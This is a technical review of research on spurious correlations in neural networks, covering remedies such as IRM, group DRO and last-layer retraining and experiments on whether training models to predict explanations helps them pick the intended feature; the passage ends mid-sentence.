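Waterbirds is a standard benchmark for partial confounding. It combines photographs of birds with land or water backgrounds, and the model must tell land birds from water birds. In the usual version, the background matches the bird in 95 per cent of the 4,795 training images. The other 240 are mismatched, and the smallest of the four combinations of bird and background has 56 images. Average accuracy hides errors on such small groups, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the combination where it does worst.

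Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, varied the strength of the correlation:

| Training images in which background matches bird | Worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy with background removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

With perfect confounding, the model did worse than a coin toss on its worst group, even with the advantage of starting from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues also used images with an easy digit in the top half and the harder, intended feature in the bottom half. Worst-group accuracy was 0 per cent when the halves always agreed in training, but the networks learned the harder half well when the two disagreed in just 1 per cent of the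 training images.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the coloured-digit benchmark. The task is to classify handwritten digits as below 5 or not, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so no rule based on shape can be right more than 75 per cent of the time. Colour matches the label 80 per cent of the time in one training set, 90 per cent in a second and 10 per cent in the test. An ordinary network scored 87.4 per cent in training and 17.1 per cent in the test. Colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so even an ideal learner would use it, and simplicity bias isn't needed to explain the result.

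The amount of data also matters when confounding is partial. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The total length for a rule p and N examples is

L(p) + N × h(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and h(p) is the average number of bits needed to describe each label once the rule has made its prediction. A simple rule has a small L, and an accurate rule has a small h. If the shape rule takes 2,000 bits more to describe than the colour rule but saves half a bit per label, the best choice switches from colour to shape at 4,000 examples. Under perfect confounding the saving is zero, so the switch never comes.

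To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with different amounts of data. The networks moved from colour to shape at about the predicted point, though gradually. In a second set of experiments, they added one of many small watermarks to each image. Together, the watermarks predicted the label better than shape did but took a lot of data to learn. The networks relied on shape until they had enough examples to use the watermarks. More data can therefore improve OOD generalisation up to a point and then damage it. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining on varied data makes complex features easier to learn later, which would let a model use them after fewer examples.

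### Remedies and the information they need

Ordinary training, also known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss. Three well-known alternatives change what training minimises or which data it uses.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, looks for features whose relationship to the label is the same in every environment. It splits the model into a part Φ that computes features and a classifier w that uses them:

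minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), subject to w being the best classifier on Φ in every environment e

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. On the coloured digits, a classifier that uses colour should be 80 per cent confident in one training set and 90 per cent confident in the other, so no single classifier is best in both. Shape is right 75 per cent of the time in each. The constraint is hard to compute, and the practical version, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty that grows if rescaling the model's outputs would lower the loss in some environment.

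IRM scored 66.9 per cent on the test colours, close to the 73.0 per cent of a network given only grey images. IRM needs environment labels and a spurious correlation that differs between environments.

IRMv1 has done less well elsewhere. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original code on a different set of coloured digits and found it no better than ordinary training. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes failures of IRMv1 that are clearest when colour is the dependable feature and shape the spurious one. *Gradient Starvation* points out that the good result on the original benchmark is also flawed, because researchers tuned all the competing methods on the test environment. Under those conditions, a simple penalty on large outputs reached 68.4 per cent without any environment labels.

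Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ the maximum over groups g of E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y) | g]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and a group is a combination such as "water bird on land". In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, report that the algorithm fails when applied naively to large networks. These networks can fit every training example, so every group's loss falls close to zero and poor accuracy on the rare groups appears only on new data. Combining group DRO with strong regularisation or early stopping raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. The method needs a group label for every training example.

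Last-layer retraining starts with an ordinary trained network. Kirichenko and colleagues discard its final layer, freeze everything else and fit a new final layer on a small dataset with equal numbers from each group:

minimise over w the sum of ℓ(w · φ(x), y) over the balanced data, plus λ‖w‖₁

where φ(x) is the frozen network's output just before the final layer, and the last term pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Only the small dataset needs group labels.

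The table gives worst-group accuracy on four image benchmarks. Kirichenko and colleagues report the figures for Waterbirds and for CelebA, a blond-hair recognition task in which blond men are rare. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) reports those for MetaShift and NICO++, which also test objects in unusual contexts.

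| Method | Data that need group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 88.9% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set only | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |

The comparison slightly favours last-layer retraining because it fits weights to validation data that group DRO uses only for tuning. Much of the gain also comes from balancing the groups alone. Discarding training images until the groups were equal in size, then training normally, gave 89.1 per cent on Waterbirds and 85.6 per cent on CelebA.

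Some earlier work had suggested that retraining the last layer helps even without better-balanced data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* by holding the amount of data constant and varying the ratio of minority to majority examples in both the original training and the retraining. Retraining gave significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the original training data, and ordinary training on equally balanced data did about as well. The advantage of retraining is that someone has to find and label only a small balanced set.

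IRM, group DRO and last-layer retraining cannot resolve a perfectly confounded case from the training data alone. If colour and shape agree in every environment, both are invariant, so IRM's invariance criterion rules out neither. Group DRO has no mismatched examples to upweight. Last-layer retraining can still work, but only if someone supplies mismatched examples for the second stage.

### A feature can be present but unused

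Retraining the last layer changes only how the network combines its existing features. If the retrained Waterbirds model classifies mismatched birds correctly, the frozen features must already have contained information about the bird, and the old last layer gave too much weight to the background. So a poor score on a deconfounded test doesn't show that a network failed to learn the intended feature. This supports the commenter on Krueger's post who thought that retraining the last layer might be enough to correct a confused model.

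Pretraining on ImageNet could explain the result for birds, but not for the stacked pictures, where the networks started from random weights. Each of these pictures had a digit on top and either another digit or an item of clothing below. After training on perfectly confounded data, the networks scored 0 per cent on the worst group. Yet a new linear classifier, fitted to their features on balanced data, identified the bottom half with high accuracy.

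Decoding needs a careful baseline, though, because some of what a linear classifier finds may have been there before training. Hermann and Lampinen could identify large letters made of smaller letters from the activations of an untrained AlexNet with over 60 per cent accuracy, compared with about 4 per cent for guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues ran an additional baseline on the stacked pictures and concluded that training had added to what could be decoded.

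The network also fails to extract some features in a usable form. When the top half of each image was a digit and the bottom half a car or a truck, training on perfectly confounded data left the vehicle hard to decode. Hermann and Lampinen's hard bit-string feature was reliably decodable only when the network was already using it, and more powerful nonlinear decoders did little better. The wider the gap in difficulty between the two features, the less likely it seems that the harder one can be decoded.

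Even when a network has learned the intended feature, retraining its last layer may not make it rely fully on that feature. ImageNet classifiers tend to classify by texture when it conflicts with shape, and one ResNet-50 followed shape in only 21.4 per cent of such cases. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0 per cent, whereas training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4 per cent. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) tested the method on skin lesions and found that retraining the last layer raised accuracy on the worst group, malignant lesions photographed without a patch, from 64.4 to 85.8 per cent. Accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell significantly, so the new layer may still have been using features unrelated to the disease.

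## Can predicting explanations separate confounded features?

Group DRO and last-layer retraining both depend on mismatched examples, such as a water bird photographed on land. Without such examples, the information has to come from another source, and people often get it from explanations. For example, a trainee who has only seen two drugs given together can ask a doctor which one lowers the fever. In 2022 Lampinen and colleagues tested whether explanations could also help neural networks. They trained agents to play the odd-one-out game and predict explanations of it at the same time.

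They define an explanation as a string of words that relates a situation and the agent's behaviour to the abstract structure of the task. For example, telling a cook that switching on the oven heats it for baking is an explanation, but remarking that the oven is silver is not, unless the colour matters to the task. A description therefore counts if it picks out a property that matters, and many of the explanations in the experiment are descriptions, such as the name of an object's shape.

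### The confounded game

The agent moves around a small room, which it sees as a 99 by 99 pixel image. Each episode starts with the agent in the centre and four objects around it. At each step it can move one tile in any of eight directions or stay still, and it chooses an object by walking onto it. The right object earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing. Objects come in 19 colours, 11 shapes and 6 textures.

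In the ordinary version of the game, the target is unique in only one feature. In the confounded version, it is unique in colour, shape and texture, and the other three objects match one another in those features. All four objects are also in the same type of position, such as against a wall, because these agents learn position most easily and could otherwise have used it as another shortcut.

For the deconfounded test, the program picks a common colour, shape and texture, plus a rare version of each, and gives each rare version to a different object:

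| Stage | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 | Object 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | red striped triangle | blue solid circle | blue solid circle | blue solid circle |
| Test | red solid circle | blue solid triangle | blue striped circle | blue solid circle |

The fourth test object is a distractor with no unique feature, so an agent that chooses it is not following any of the three rules.

### An extra output and an extra loss

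The agent's visual encoder, a convolutional network, turns each image into a vector. The agent's memory, a four-layer transformer, combines this vector with earlier ones and with the most recent reward. The memory's output, hₜ, goes to several small networks called heads. The policy head chooses the action, a value head estimates future reward, and an explanation head generates a sentence word by word. Another head reconstructs the image, which trains every agent, with or without explanations, to represent the image's content in general.

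Training minimises the sum of two losses:

L = L_task + λ L_expl

L_expl = −Σₜ Σₖ log p(wₜ,ₖ | wₜ,₁, …, wₜ,ₖ₋₁, hₜ)

L_task includes the losses for reinforcement learning and image reconstruction, and wₜ,ₖ is the k-th word of the explanation at step t. The second line is the next-word loss used to train language models. Lampinen and colleagues set λ to 0.033, which made the explanation loss about as large as the reinforcement-learning losses early in training.

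The explanation head can affect the agent's choices only through training, when the gradient of L_expl changes the encoder and memory that it shares with the policy head. The policy head does not receive the explanation head's output, and the agent never receives explanations as input, so the agent can play without the explanation head at test time.

A program writes the explanations while the agent plays. When the agent stands next to an object, it must predict a description of that object. After choosing, it must predict a sentence about why the choice was right or wrong. In the ordinary game these sentences mention every relevant feature, but in the confounded experiment they mention only one dimension. In examples from the slides of a July 2023 lecture by Lampinen, an agent that chose wrongly would have to predict "Incorrect, other objects are triangles" in the shape condition, and the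 same sentence with "purple" instead of "triangles" in the colour condition. The agents start with no knowledge of language, so "triangle" is at first just one of 1,000 tokens in their vocabulary.

### What the agents chose

Lampinen and colleagues trained agents under four conditions, with three random seeds per condition. The table gives the average share of test rounds in which agents chose each object near the end of training, with the standard deviation across seeds. For agents trained with explanations, it includes only the choice that matched the explained dimension.

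| Explanations in training | Chose the odd colour | Chose the odd shape | Chose the odd texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% ± 2.6 | 24.2% ± 7.6 | 15.4% ± 6.7 |
| Colour only | 95.5% ± 0.9 | | |
| Shape only | | 87.5% ± 2.9 | |
| Texture only | | | 86.2% ± 0.9 |

The paper's chance level is the rate expected from a random choice among "valid objects", which is 33 per cent if only the three odd objects are valid and 25 per cent if the distractor is too. Either way, agents without explanations favoured colour, though much less strongly than some of the image classifiers, which ignored a harder feature altogether. Explanations about texture had the largest effect, raising the share of texture choices from about 15 to 86 per cent.

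Training with explanations also made the runs more alike. Without explanations, the share of shape and texture choices varied considerably between seeds, as one might expect when the training data don't determine which feature to use and small differences in the starting weights can decide it. The standard deviations are rough, with only three runs per condition, but the differences between conditions are many times larger.

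These agents learned by acting, but their actions could not resolve the confounding. An agent could walk to any object and see whether it earned a reward, but it could not produce a red circle next to a blue triangle. In other versions of the game, agents have a magic wand that changes an object's features, so they can create and test such combinations.

### The same result from imitation

Reinforcement learning might still have contributed something, since the agents received explanations of their own choices, including their mistakes. In 2023 Lampinen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with purely passive learners. A hand-written expert program played the confounded game, and the agents learned by behavioural cloning to predict its recorded actions. The task loss became

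L_task = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

where aₜ is the expert's action at step t, o₁ to oₜ are the observations so far, and π is the probability that the agent's policy assigns to that action. The explanation loss worked as before, with λ at 0.1. The agents never saw the same episode twice, a condition chosen to resemble the training of language models, which often see most of their text only once.

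The expert's actions don't show which dimension matters, since all three rules lead to the same object in training. Because the expert nearly always chooses correctly, the passive learner would see few or no explanations of mistakes.

Imitators trained on explanations about shape again tended to choose the odd shape in the deconfounded test, and the same held for colour and texture. Lampinen and colleagues describe the generalisation as nearly perfect, but they plot the results as training curves and do not give exact percentages or the number of seeds for this experiment. The plot also leaves out agents trained without explanations, so it does not show which feature imitation alone would have favoured.

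Comparing the three conditions makes up for much of that. If imitators preferred colour, they would have chosen the odd colour whatever the explanations were about. The game and the expert were the same in all three conditions, so the explanations must account for the difference in the imitators' choices. The effect therefore does not require acting during training.

### How naming a feature changes a choice

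In the training episodes, the object with the odd colour always has the odd shape, so uniqueness in colour is confounded with uniqueness in shape. Particular colours are not tied to particular shapes, so the target may be a red triangle in one episode, a green triangle in the next and a red square in the one after that.

This recombination lets the agent learn what the words refer to. After one episode with a red striped triangle, the token "triangle" could stand for its colour, its texture or its shape. A green striped triangle with the same description rules out colour, and a solid one rules out texture. The agent learns to represent shape because doing so lowers its loss, not because it reasons through these steps. If colours and shapes combine at random, an encoder that retained only colour could name the shape correctly one time in eleven at best, with an average loss of at least ln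 11 ≈ 2.4 on that word, while an encoder that retained shape could bring the loss close to zero.

However, the agent could represent shape perfectly and still not use it to choose. An agent that walked to the object with the odd colour and then correctly named its shape would earn every reward in training and predict every explanation. So would an agent that walked to the one with the odd shape. L is equally low for both, so minimising it does not by itself determine how the agent will behave in the test.

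Lampinen suggests in lecture slides that predicting explanations has this effect because the explained features "just become salient". This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks rely more on features they can extract more easily. The earlier two-feature calculation illustrates how this could work. In that calculation, each feature's share of the score grew with the square of its signal, and colour dominated because its signal was three times as strong as shape's. If predicting explanations made the shape signal twice as strong as the colour signal, shape would receive four-fifths of the score, and the model would give the shape answer a probability of about 94 per cent when the features conflict.

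If the explanations only doubled the original shape signal, it would still be weaker than the colour signal, and the model would give the colour answer a probability of about 85 per cent. On this account, an explanation has to make the intended feature more available than its rival, not just detectable. The experiment measured choices rather than signal strengths, so it does not show that this happened inside the agents. The timing is compatible with this account, though. Lampinen and colleagues found that agents in the ordinary game learned to predict the explanations well before they mastered the task, so the explained features could already have been prominent while the policy was still forming.

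### Does the explanation simply supply the missing label?

An obvious objection is that adding explanations means the training data are no longer perfectly confounded. The images and rewards do not show whether colour or shape determines the reward, but the explanations vary with shape and not with colour. They label only one feature, so it is not very surprising that the agent favours it.

The objection is correct about the data. Neither experiment shows a learner extracting a causal fact from data that do not contain it. The results also don't conflict with the theory, which concerns what can be inferred from the images, rewards and actions alone. Lampinen and colleagues effectively accept this when they write that passive learners can generalise from "otherwise perfectly-confounded" data.

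But the label that the explanations supply is less informative than it looks. An English speaker who reads that a choice is correct because the object is uniquely triangular learns the rule of the game. The agent has learned the words from scratch and can predict most of the sentence without understanding that rule. In the reinforcement-learning version, its memory receives the latest reward, so it can predict every word but the last from the reward alone. Only the last word, which names the shape, requires information about the object. The descriptions that the agent predicts before choosing do not mention the reward.

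So the agent can learn each object's shape from the explanations, but its loss does not require it to use any information in them that shape earns the reward. A Bayesian learner who treated the words as irrelevant to the reward would keep the same odds on the colour and shape rules. To change them, it would have to assume that teachers tend to mention what matters. The networks behaved as if they made this assumption because of how they learn, not because they knew anything about teachers. The objection therefore explains where the new information came from but not why the agents used it to choose objects.

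Explanations also helped in the ordinary game, where the target is unique in only one dimension and the rewards are therefore enough to determine the rule. Lampinen and colleagues found that explanations raised success from 61.9 to 91.3 per cent in the two-dimensional room, and from 29.5 to 92.7 per cent in a three-dimensional version that the agent sees in first person. These agents could in principle have learned the rule without explanations, so this benefit is different from helping an agent choose between rules that fit the data equally well.

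Choosing between rules may take less supervision with a few ordinary labels than with explanations. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) presents a method that uses unlabelled examples from the new conditions to learn several different ways to fit the training data, then selects one using a few labels from those conditions. In the odd-one-out game, a single labelled test round would be enough to choose between colour, shape and texture, whereas the agents in the explanation experiments predicted sentences throughout training.

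That comparison depends on being able to obtain examples in which the features disagree. A teacher can name the shape of a red triangle without finding a red circle, and a doctor who knows how two drugs work can say which one lowers a fever even if every patient in the records took both. Explanations are most useful when, as in these cases, a deconfounded example would be expensive, dangerous or impossible to produce.

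A similar idea has been applied in robotics, where a robot that learns from recorded demonstrations may tie a person's movements to irrelevant parts of the scene. In *CIVIL* (2025), people who demonstrate a task also place physical markers and give spoken instructions to show which objects and positions guided their decisions. The training algorithm uses the instructions to mask irrelevant parts of the image and the markers to learn a compact set of features. The robot needs neither markers nor instructions when it later works alone, and it can handle arrangements outside its training data. Masking is a stronger intervention than an auxiliary explanation target because it removes the competing features, whereas the odd-one-out agents could still see every colour.

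Lampinen and colleagues see the added information as part of what makes the result relevant to language models, whose training text contains many explanations. Judea Pearl argued that a learning system remains at the level of association as long as it optimises some property of its data without "reference to the world outside the data". Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations could provide this reference. This is reasonable, provided that the writer of the explanation had another way to learn the facts, such as an experiment. An explanation guessed from the same confounded records would add a label but no evidence about the cause.

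Anthropic found a similar pattern in a 2026 experiment on language models. Researchers trained two models on synthetic documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, affordability in one set and pro-American values in the other. They then fine-tuned both models identically on those preferences, and each model generalised towards the value in its own documents. *Model Spec Midtraining*, a forum post on the work, starts from the hypothesis that demonstrations often do not fully specify the intended generalisation. Unlike the odd-one-out agents, these models were pretrained before training on the explanations, so they may have used the meaning of the reasons as well as which features the text made prominent.

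### Wrong explanations

The odd-one-out agents followed whichever dimension the explanations mentioned, although the rewards were the same in every condition. They had no way to detect a wrong explanation during training, and a wrong one would have been worse than none. Suppose that shape is the true basis of the reward and a mistaken teacher talks about texture. Agents trained on texture explanations chose the odd texture 86.2 per cent of the time, so they could have chosen the odd shape in at most 13.8 per cent of rounds, compared with 24.2 per cent for agents with no explanations.

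Lampinen warns in lecture slides that explanations can overcome confounding only if they are present and accurate, which is "far from guaranteed". The slides note that the internet contains conspiracy theories as well as many correct explanations, and that the experiments used high-quality data. In the confounded game, each agent that received explanations heard about only one dimension throughout training. The results do not show what an agent would do if 90% of explanations mentioned shape and 10% mentioned texture. Such a mixture is closer to what a language model encounters when writers disagree about a cause.

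The teacher also has to know the correct explanation. On the Causal Bandits Podcast, Lampinen described the method as a way to use what one already knows about a task, such as why an agent received a reward, and added that researchers know rather little about the structure of internet data. In the game, the program that generated the objects could write a correct explanation at every step. Elsewhere, Lampinen and colleagues expect that people may have to write the explanations, because a pretrained model might be able to describe a scene without knowing which parts of it matter. They also point out that deep learning has been especially promising in areas such as protein structure prediction, which people do not understand well enough to explain.

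## Does the content of the explanation matter?

Training an agent to predict explanations as well as actions might help regardless of what the explanations mean, because a second target can act as regularisation. Regularisation is anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. It can also change which feature a model uses, as the penalty on large outputs did with the coloured digits. To test whether content matters, researchers have replaced explanations with other targets, or scrambled them so that the words remain but no longer fit the example.

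### Rival targets in the odd-one-out game

Lampinen and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system at a time, to find out why explanations helped in the ordinary game, where only one feature makes the target unique. They plot the results as learning curves, most based on two to five runs, so only large differences mean much.

The agents without explanations were also trained to reconstruct the image, which provides far more feedback than a short sentence does. Agents with explanations and no reconstruction still did well, so the amount of feedback can't be what matters. Reconstruction may help little because the four objects, which each fill one tile of an 11 by 11 room, make up only about 3 per cent of the image, so an agent can get most of the picture right while representing their shapes and textures poorly.

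Random explanations did not help either. In this control, the program drew each sentence from all those possible in any room. The sentences had normal grammar and vocabulary, but nothing in the image helped to predict them. At best, an agent could learn how common each word was, which requires no knowledge of the objects.

The program could also choose sentences that fitted the room but ignored what the agent was doing. An agent standing next to a blue circle might then have to predict the description of a red triangle across the room. These agents eventually did about as well as agents with normal explanations, but they learned much more slowly. They learned nothing in harder tasks that required experiments.

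Explanations helped only when agents had to predict them. Agents that received them as input did no better than agents without them, and agents that both received and predicted them did worse than agents that only predicted them. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the agents that did both copied the explanation from input to output, which they could do without looking at the object.

Another result is harder to fit with the idea that explanations work by making features easier to extract. In half of their episodes, some agents received an instruction such as "red" and earned a reward for choosing the matching object. They learned to recognise the features, but they learned the odd-one-out game no faster than agents without this training. The evidence is thin, with only two runs per condition, but it suggests that recognising a feature isn't enough to speed up learning. It may matter that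 the agent has to name the feature while playing the game where that feature matters.

Explanations also made no difference when the answer could depend only on position or colour, the easiest features, but they sped up learning when it depended on shape or texture.

### Language models and a planted cue

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) ran a comparable test on language models in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*. The models are now dated, as the largest was GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, but the design is still useful because the researchers knew exactly which spurious cue they had planted.

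Each training set had 1,000 examples. The cue appeared in every example with one label and in none with the other, so cue and label were perfectly confounded. The researchers used four cues: a long text, a first verb in the present tense, a plural first noun, and membership in a cluster of similar texts that a program had found. The test examples came from the original data, without the planted correlation, so a model that followed only the cue would score about 50 per cent.

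One group of models learned to give only the label, while the other learned to write a short explanation before it. People had written the training explanations to justify the answers, without knowing about any cue. The table gives GPT-3's accuracy on four tasks, averaged over the planted cues.

| Task | No cue: labels only | No cue: with explanations | Cue: labels only | Cue: with explanations |
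|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the more plausible sentence (ComVE) | 97.0% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 91.7% |
| Checking factual claims (CREAK) | 84.2% | 85.0% | 69.1% | 79.1% |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another (e-SNLI) | 91.6% | 89.2% | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| Spotting offensive posts (SBIC) | 79.0% | 75.0% | 67.9% | 70.4% |

Explanations cut the loss of accuracy from 20.3 to 4.9 percentage points on e-SNLI and from 15.1 to 6.0 on CREAK. They made little difference on ComVE, where the model had hardly used the cues. They also failed when a post's length predicted whether it was offensive, even though the model had used that cue heavily. Accuracy there was 50.4 per cent without explanations and 53.4 per cent with them, so both models were mostly classifying posts by length.

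To test whether content mattered, Ludan and colleagues swapped explanations between CREAK or e-SNLI examples that had the same label, so a true claim about the Liberty Bell could come with the explanation of some other true claim. Across the three cues in this test, real explanations raised accuracy by an average of 10.25 points and swapped ones by 2.85.

That quarter may not be the effect of regularisation, because a swapped explanation still fits the label and shows the model what sort of reason counts in the task. On CREAK, the reported average correlation between the cue and the model's predictions also understates how much models trained with swapped explanations depend on the cue. The average is 0.116, compared with 0.253 for real explanations, but it combines values of 0.457, 0.319 and −0.427, and a model whose predictions run strongly against a cue still depends on it. If we ignore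 the signs, the average is 0.40 for swapped explanations, compared with 0.57 for labels only.

Unlike the odd-one-out agents, whose explanation head played no part in their choices, these models wrote an explanation before answering, both in training and in the test. The explanations could therefore have helped by changing what the models learned, or by giving them relevant text to base their answers on. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) also reports that models given reasons did best on clean tests after training on data with spurious features.

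### When random words help

The best evidence for regularisation comes from Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B to rate six sets of conversations for naturalness, comprehensiveness and relevance. Training with explanations lowered the error in all 18 combinations of conversation set and rating.

Training on random dictionary words in place of the explanations gave little benefit, and on some datasets none. Words from the real explanations helped, even when they were shuffled and had no connection to the conversation or its score. Averaging the reported errors for naturalness over the six datasets gives a mean squared error of 0.0180 for training on scores alone, 0.0161 with shuffled words and 0.0125 with real explanations. The shuffled words thus provided about a third of the benefit.

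Overfitting could partly explain why shuffled words helped here, while random sentences did nothing for the odd-one-out agents. Shah and colleagues' models trained on a fixed set of 10,000 conversations, and those without explanations often began to overfit after one pass. The odd-one-out game kept producing new episodes, so regularisation would help less there. However, the shuffled words already helped after a single pass, and if they acted only as noise, dictionary words should have worked just as well. Even out of order, words such as "repetitive" or "tone" may help the model pick out relevant features of a conversation.

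Shah and colleagues tested models on conversations from other sources. Explanations lowered the error for naturalness in 27 of the 30 pairings of a training set with a different test set. This is a gain in OOD generalisation, but a model could achieve it by using the same features more consistently. The study did not plant a cue or run a deconfounded test, so its results are better evidence about accuracy than about which features the models used.

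### Why rationales sometimes hurt

Research on language models often calls such explanations rationales, meaning text that reasons towards an answer or justifies it. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks with and without rationales. When trained with rationales, the model wrote one before its answer. Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on all four sets of maths problems but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks.

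The harder the task was for a model trained on labels alone, the more rationales helped. Zhu and colleagues fitted a line to this relationship, but their printed equation has a plus sign where the trend they describe requires a minus. With the sign corrected, it is

change in accuracy ≈ 0.673 − 0.803 × (accuracy with labels only)

On this line, rationales add about 35 points when the label-only model scores 40 per cent, and they start to lower the score once that model reaches about 84 per cent. These figures are a rough guide for one model, but they fit the earlier experiment, where explanations slightly lowered GPT-3's accuracy on three of the four tasks when there was no misleading cue.

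Zhu and colleagues also replaced each rationale with a run of placeholder tokens of the same length. Accuracy returned to the label-only level, so the harm came from the meaning of the rationales rather than the longer output. In 100 cases where only the model with rationales was wrong, the rationale contained faulty or off-topic reasoning in 75 and merely restated the problem in 23. For example, a model might classify a news story about a technology company's conference as business because it had just written about the company's decisions.

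The order of the label and rationale in training also matters, as does the method of combining them. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods on Chinese language tasks such as classifying topics and detecting a writer's stance. The table shows average scores for models with 0.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. In the test, the models in the second row wrote a rationale before answering, and all the others answered directly.

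| Training target | 0.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Rationale, then label | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Label, then rationale | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Label and rationale as separate examples, one shared loss | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Label and rationale as separate examples, two losses added together | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Only the last method beat training on labels alone at every size. A shared loss averages over all tokens, so if the label is one token and the rationale is 99, the label receives 1 per cent of the weight. The last method averages the two losses separately and then adds them:

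L = (average loss per label token) + (average loss per rationale token)

The odd-one-out agents likewise had a separate explanation loss. Some of the reported harm from rationales may therefore come from neglecting the label during training.

This also helps explain conflicting results on model size. Ludan and colleagues found that explanations helped large models more. With a planted cue, explanations raised accuracy by 6.85 points for the largest GPT-3 model and 1.78 for the smallest (2.7 billion parameters). Without a cue, they lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 13.2 points. In contrast, Shi and colleagues' best method gained 3.6 points for the smallest model and only 0.4 for the largest. Poor explanations from small models could account for the difference. If a model has to write an explanation before it answers, mistakes in the explanation will harm the answer, but a model that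 only writes explanations during training can answer without them.

Shi and colleagues also tested models on tasks left out of training. Adding rationales with separate losses beat label-only training in all 12 combinations of task and model size. On Chinese linguistics, the 0.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 26.9 to 41.1, while the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose only from 52.4 to 53.2.

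The quality of the explanations seems to matter less, at least above a certain level. GPT-3 could write its own training explanations when given the right label and ten human-written examples. These raised accuracy by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human-written explanations. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that rationales from stronger models did not change which tasks benefited.

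In 2021 Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal proposed a framework that distinguishes explanations used as targets, as inputs and as priors, or starting assumptions. Lampinen and colleagues report that Hase and Bansal found no improvement from explanations as targets but some benefit from retrieving relevant explanations for the model to read. The later results suggest distinguishing two uses of explanations as targets. A model may have to write an explanation before every answer, or it may predict explanations only in training, as the odd-one-out agents did, and results for one use are weak evidence about the other.

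### Explanations in a prompt

Users can also put explanations in a prompt, alongside a few solved examples. This doesn't change the model's weights, so regularisation during training can't explain any effect. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) gave four models six solved examples in each prompt. Compared with matched explanations, swapping explanations between examples from the same dataset lowered accuracy by an average of 4 to 10 points, depending on their source. The content therefore mattered, although the models still did reasonably well with swapped explanations.

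The gains from adding explanations at all are harder to interpret. On a test of recognising sarcasm, explanations written by other language models raised average accuracy from 58.7 per cent to about 81 per cent, but these prompts also asked the model to explain its own answer. Telling a model to reason step by step, with no examples, gave 75.2 per cent. Much of the gain may therefore come from the model writing out its reasoning rather than from the explanations it read.

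Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, used HANS and PAWS, which are closer to a deconfounded test. Sentences that share most of their words usually have similar meanings, but these test sets contain many pairs that share words and differ in meaning. A model that relies on shared words will get these pairs wrong.

With GPT-4o, explaining the correct label of each example did not help. Accuracy went from 88.1 to 86.4 per cent on HANS and from 65.2 to 63.8 per cent on PAWS, and both changes were within the variation between runs. Explaining why each possible label might apply, including the wrong ones, raised accuracy on PAWS to 70.9 per cent. It made little difference on HANS and lowered accuracy on ordinary paraphrase questions from 83.7 to 78.9 per cent. An explanation of the right answer may therefore do little to counter a shortcut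 unless it also shows why the shortcut is unreliable.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive experiment would use perfectly confounded training data and vary only the explanations. One group of models would predict sentences that name colour, and a second would predict sentences of the same length and form that name shape. A third group would predict the same sentences in scrambled order, and a fourth would have no extra target. Every model would then take a deconfounded test without writing an explanation first, so that the sentences could affect its answers only through training.

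If the content of the explanations matters, the models should choose by whichever feature their explanations name, colour or shape. If any extra target has the same effect, all three groups with sentences should shift in the same direction. The scrambling needs two versions, one that swaps sentences only between examples with the same label, which preserves their link with the answer, and one that swaps them freely, which removes it. Comparing the two would show how much that link contributes.

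Much of this experiment exists, but in separate pieces:

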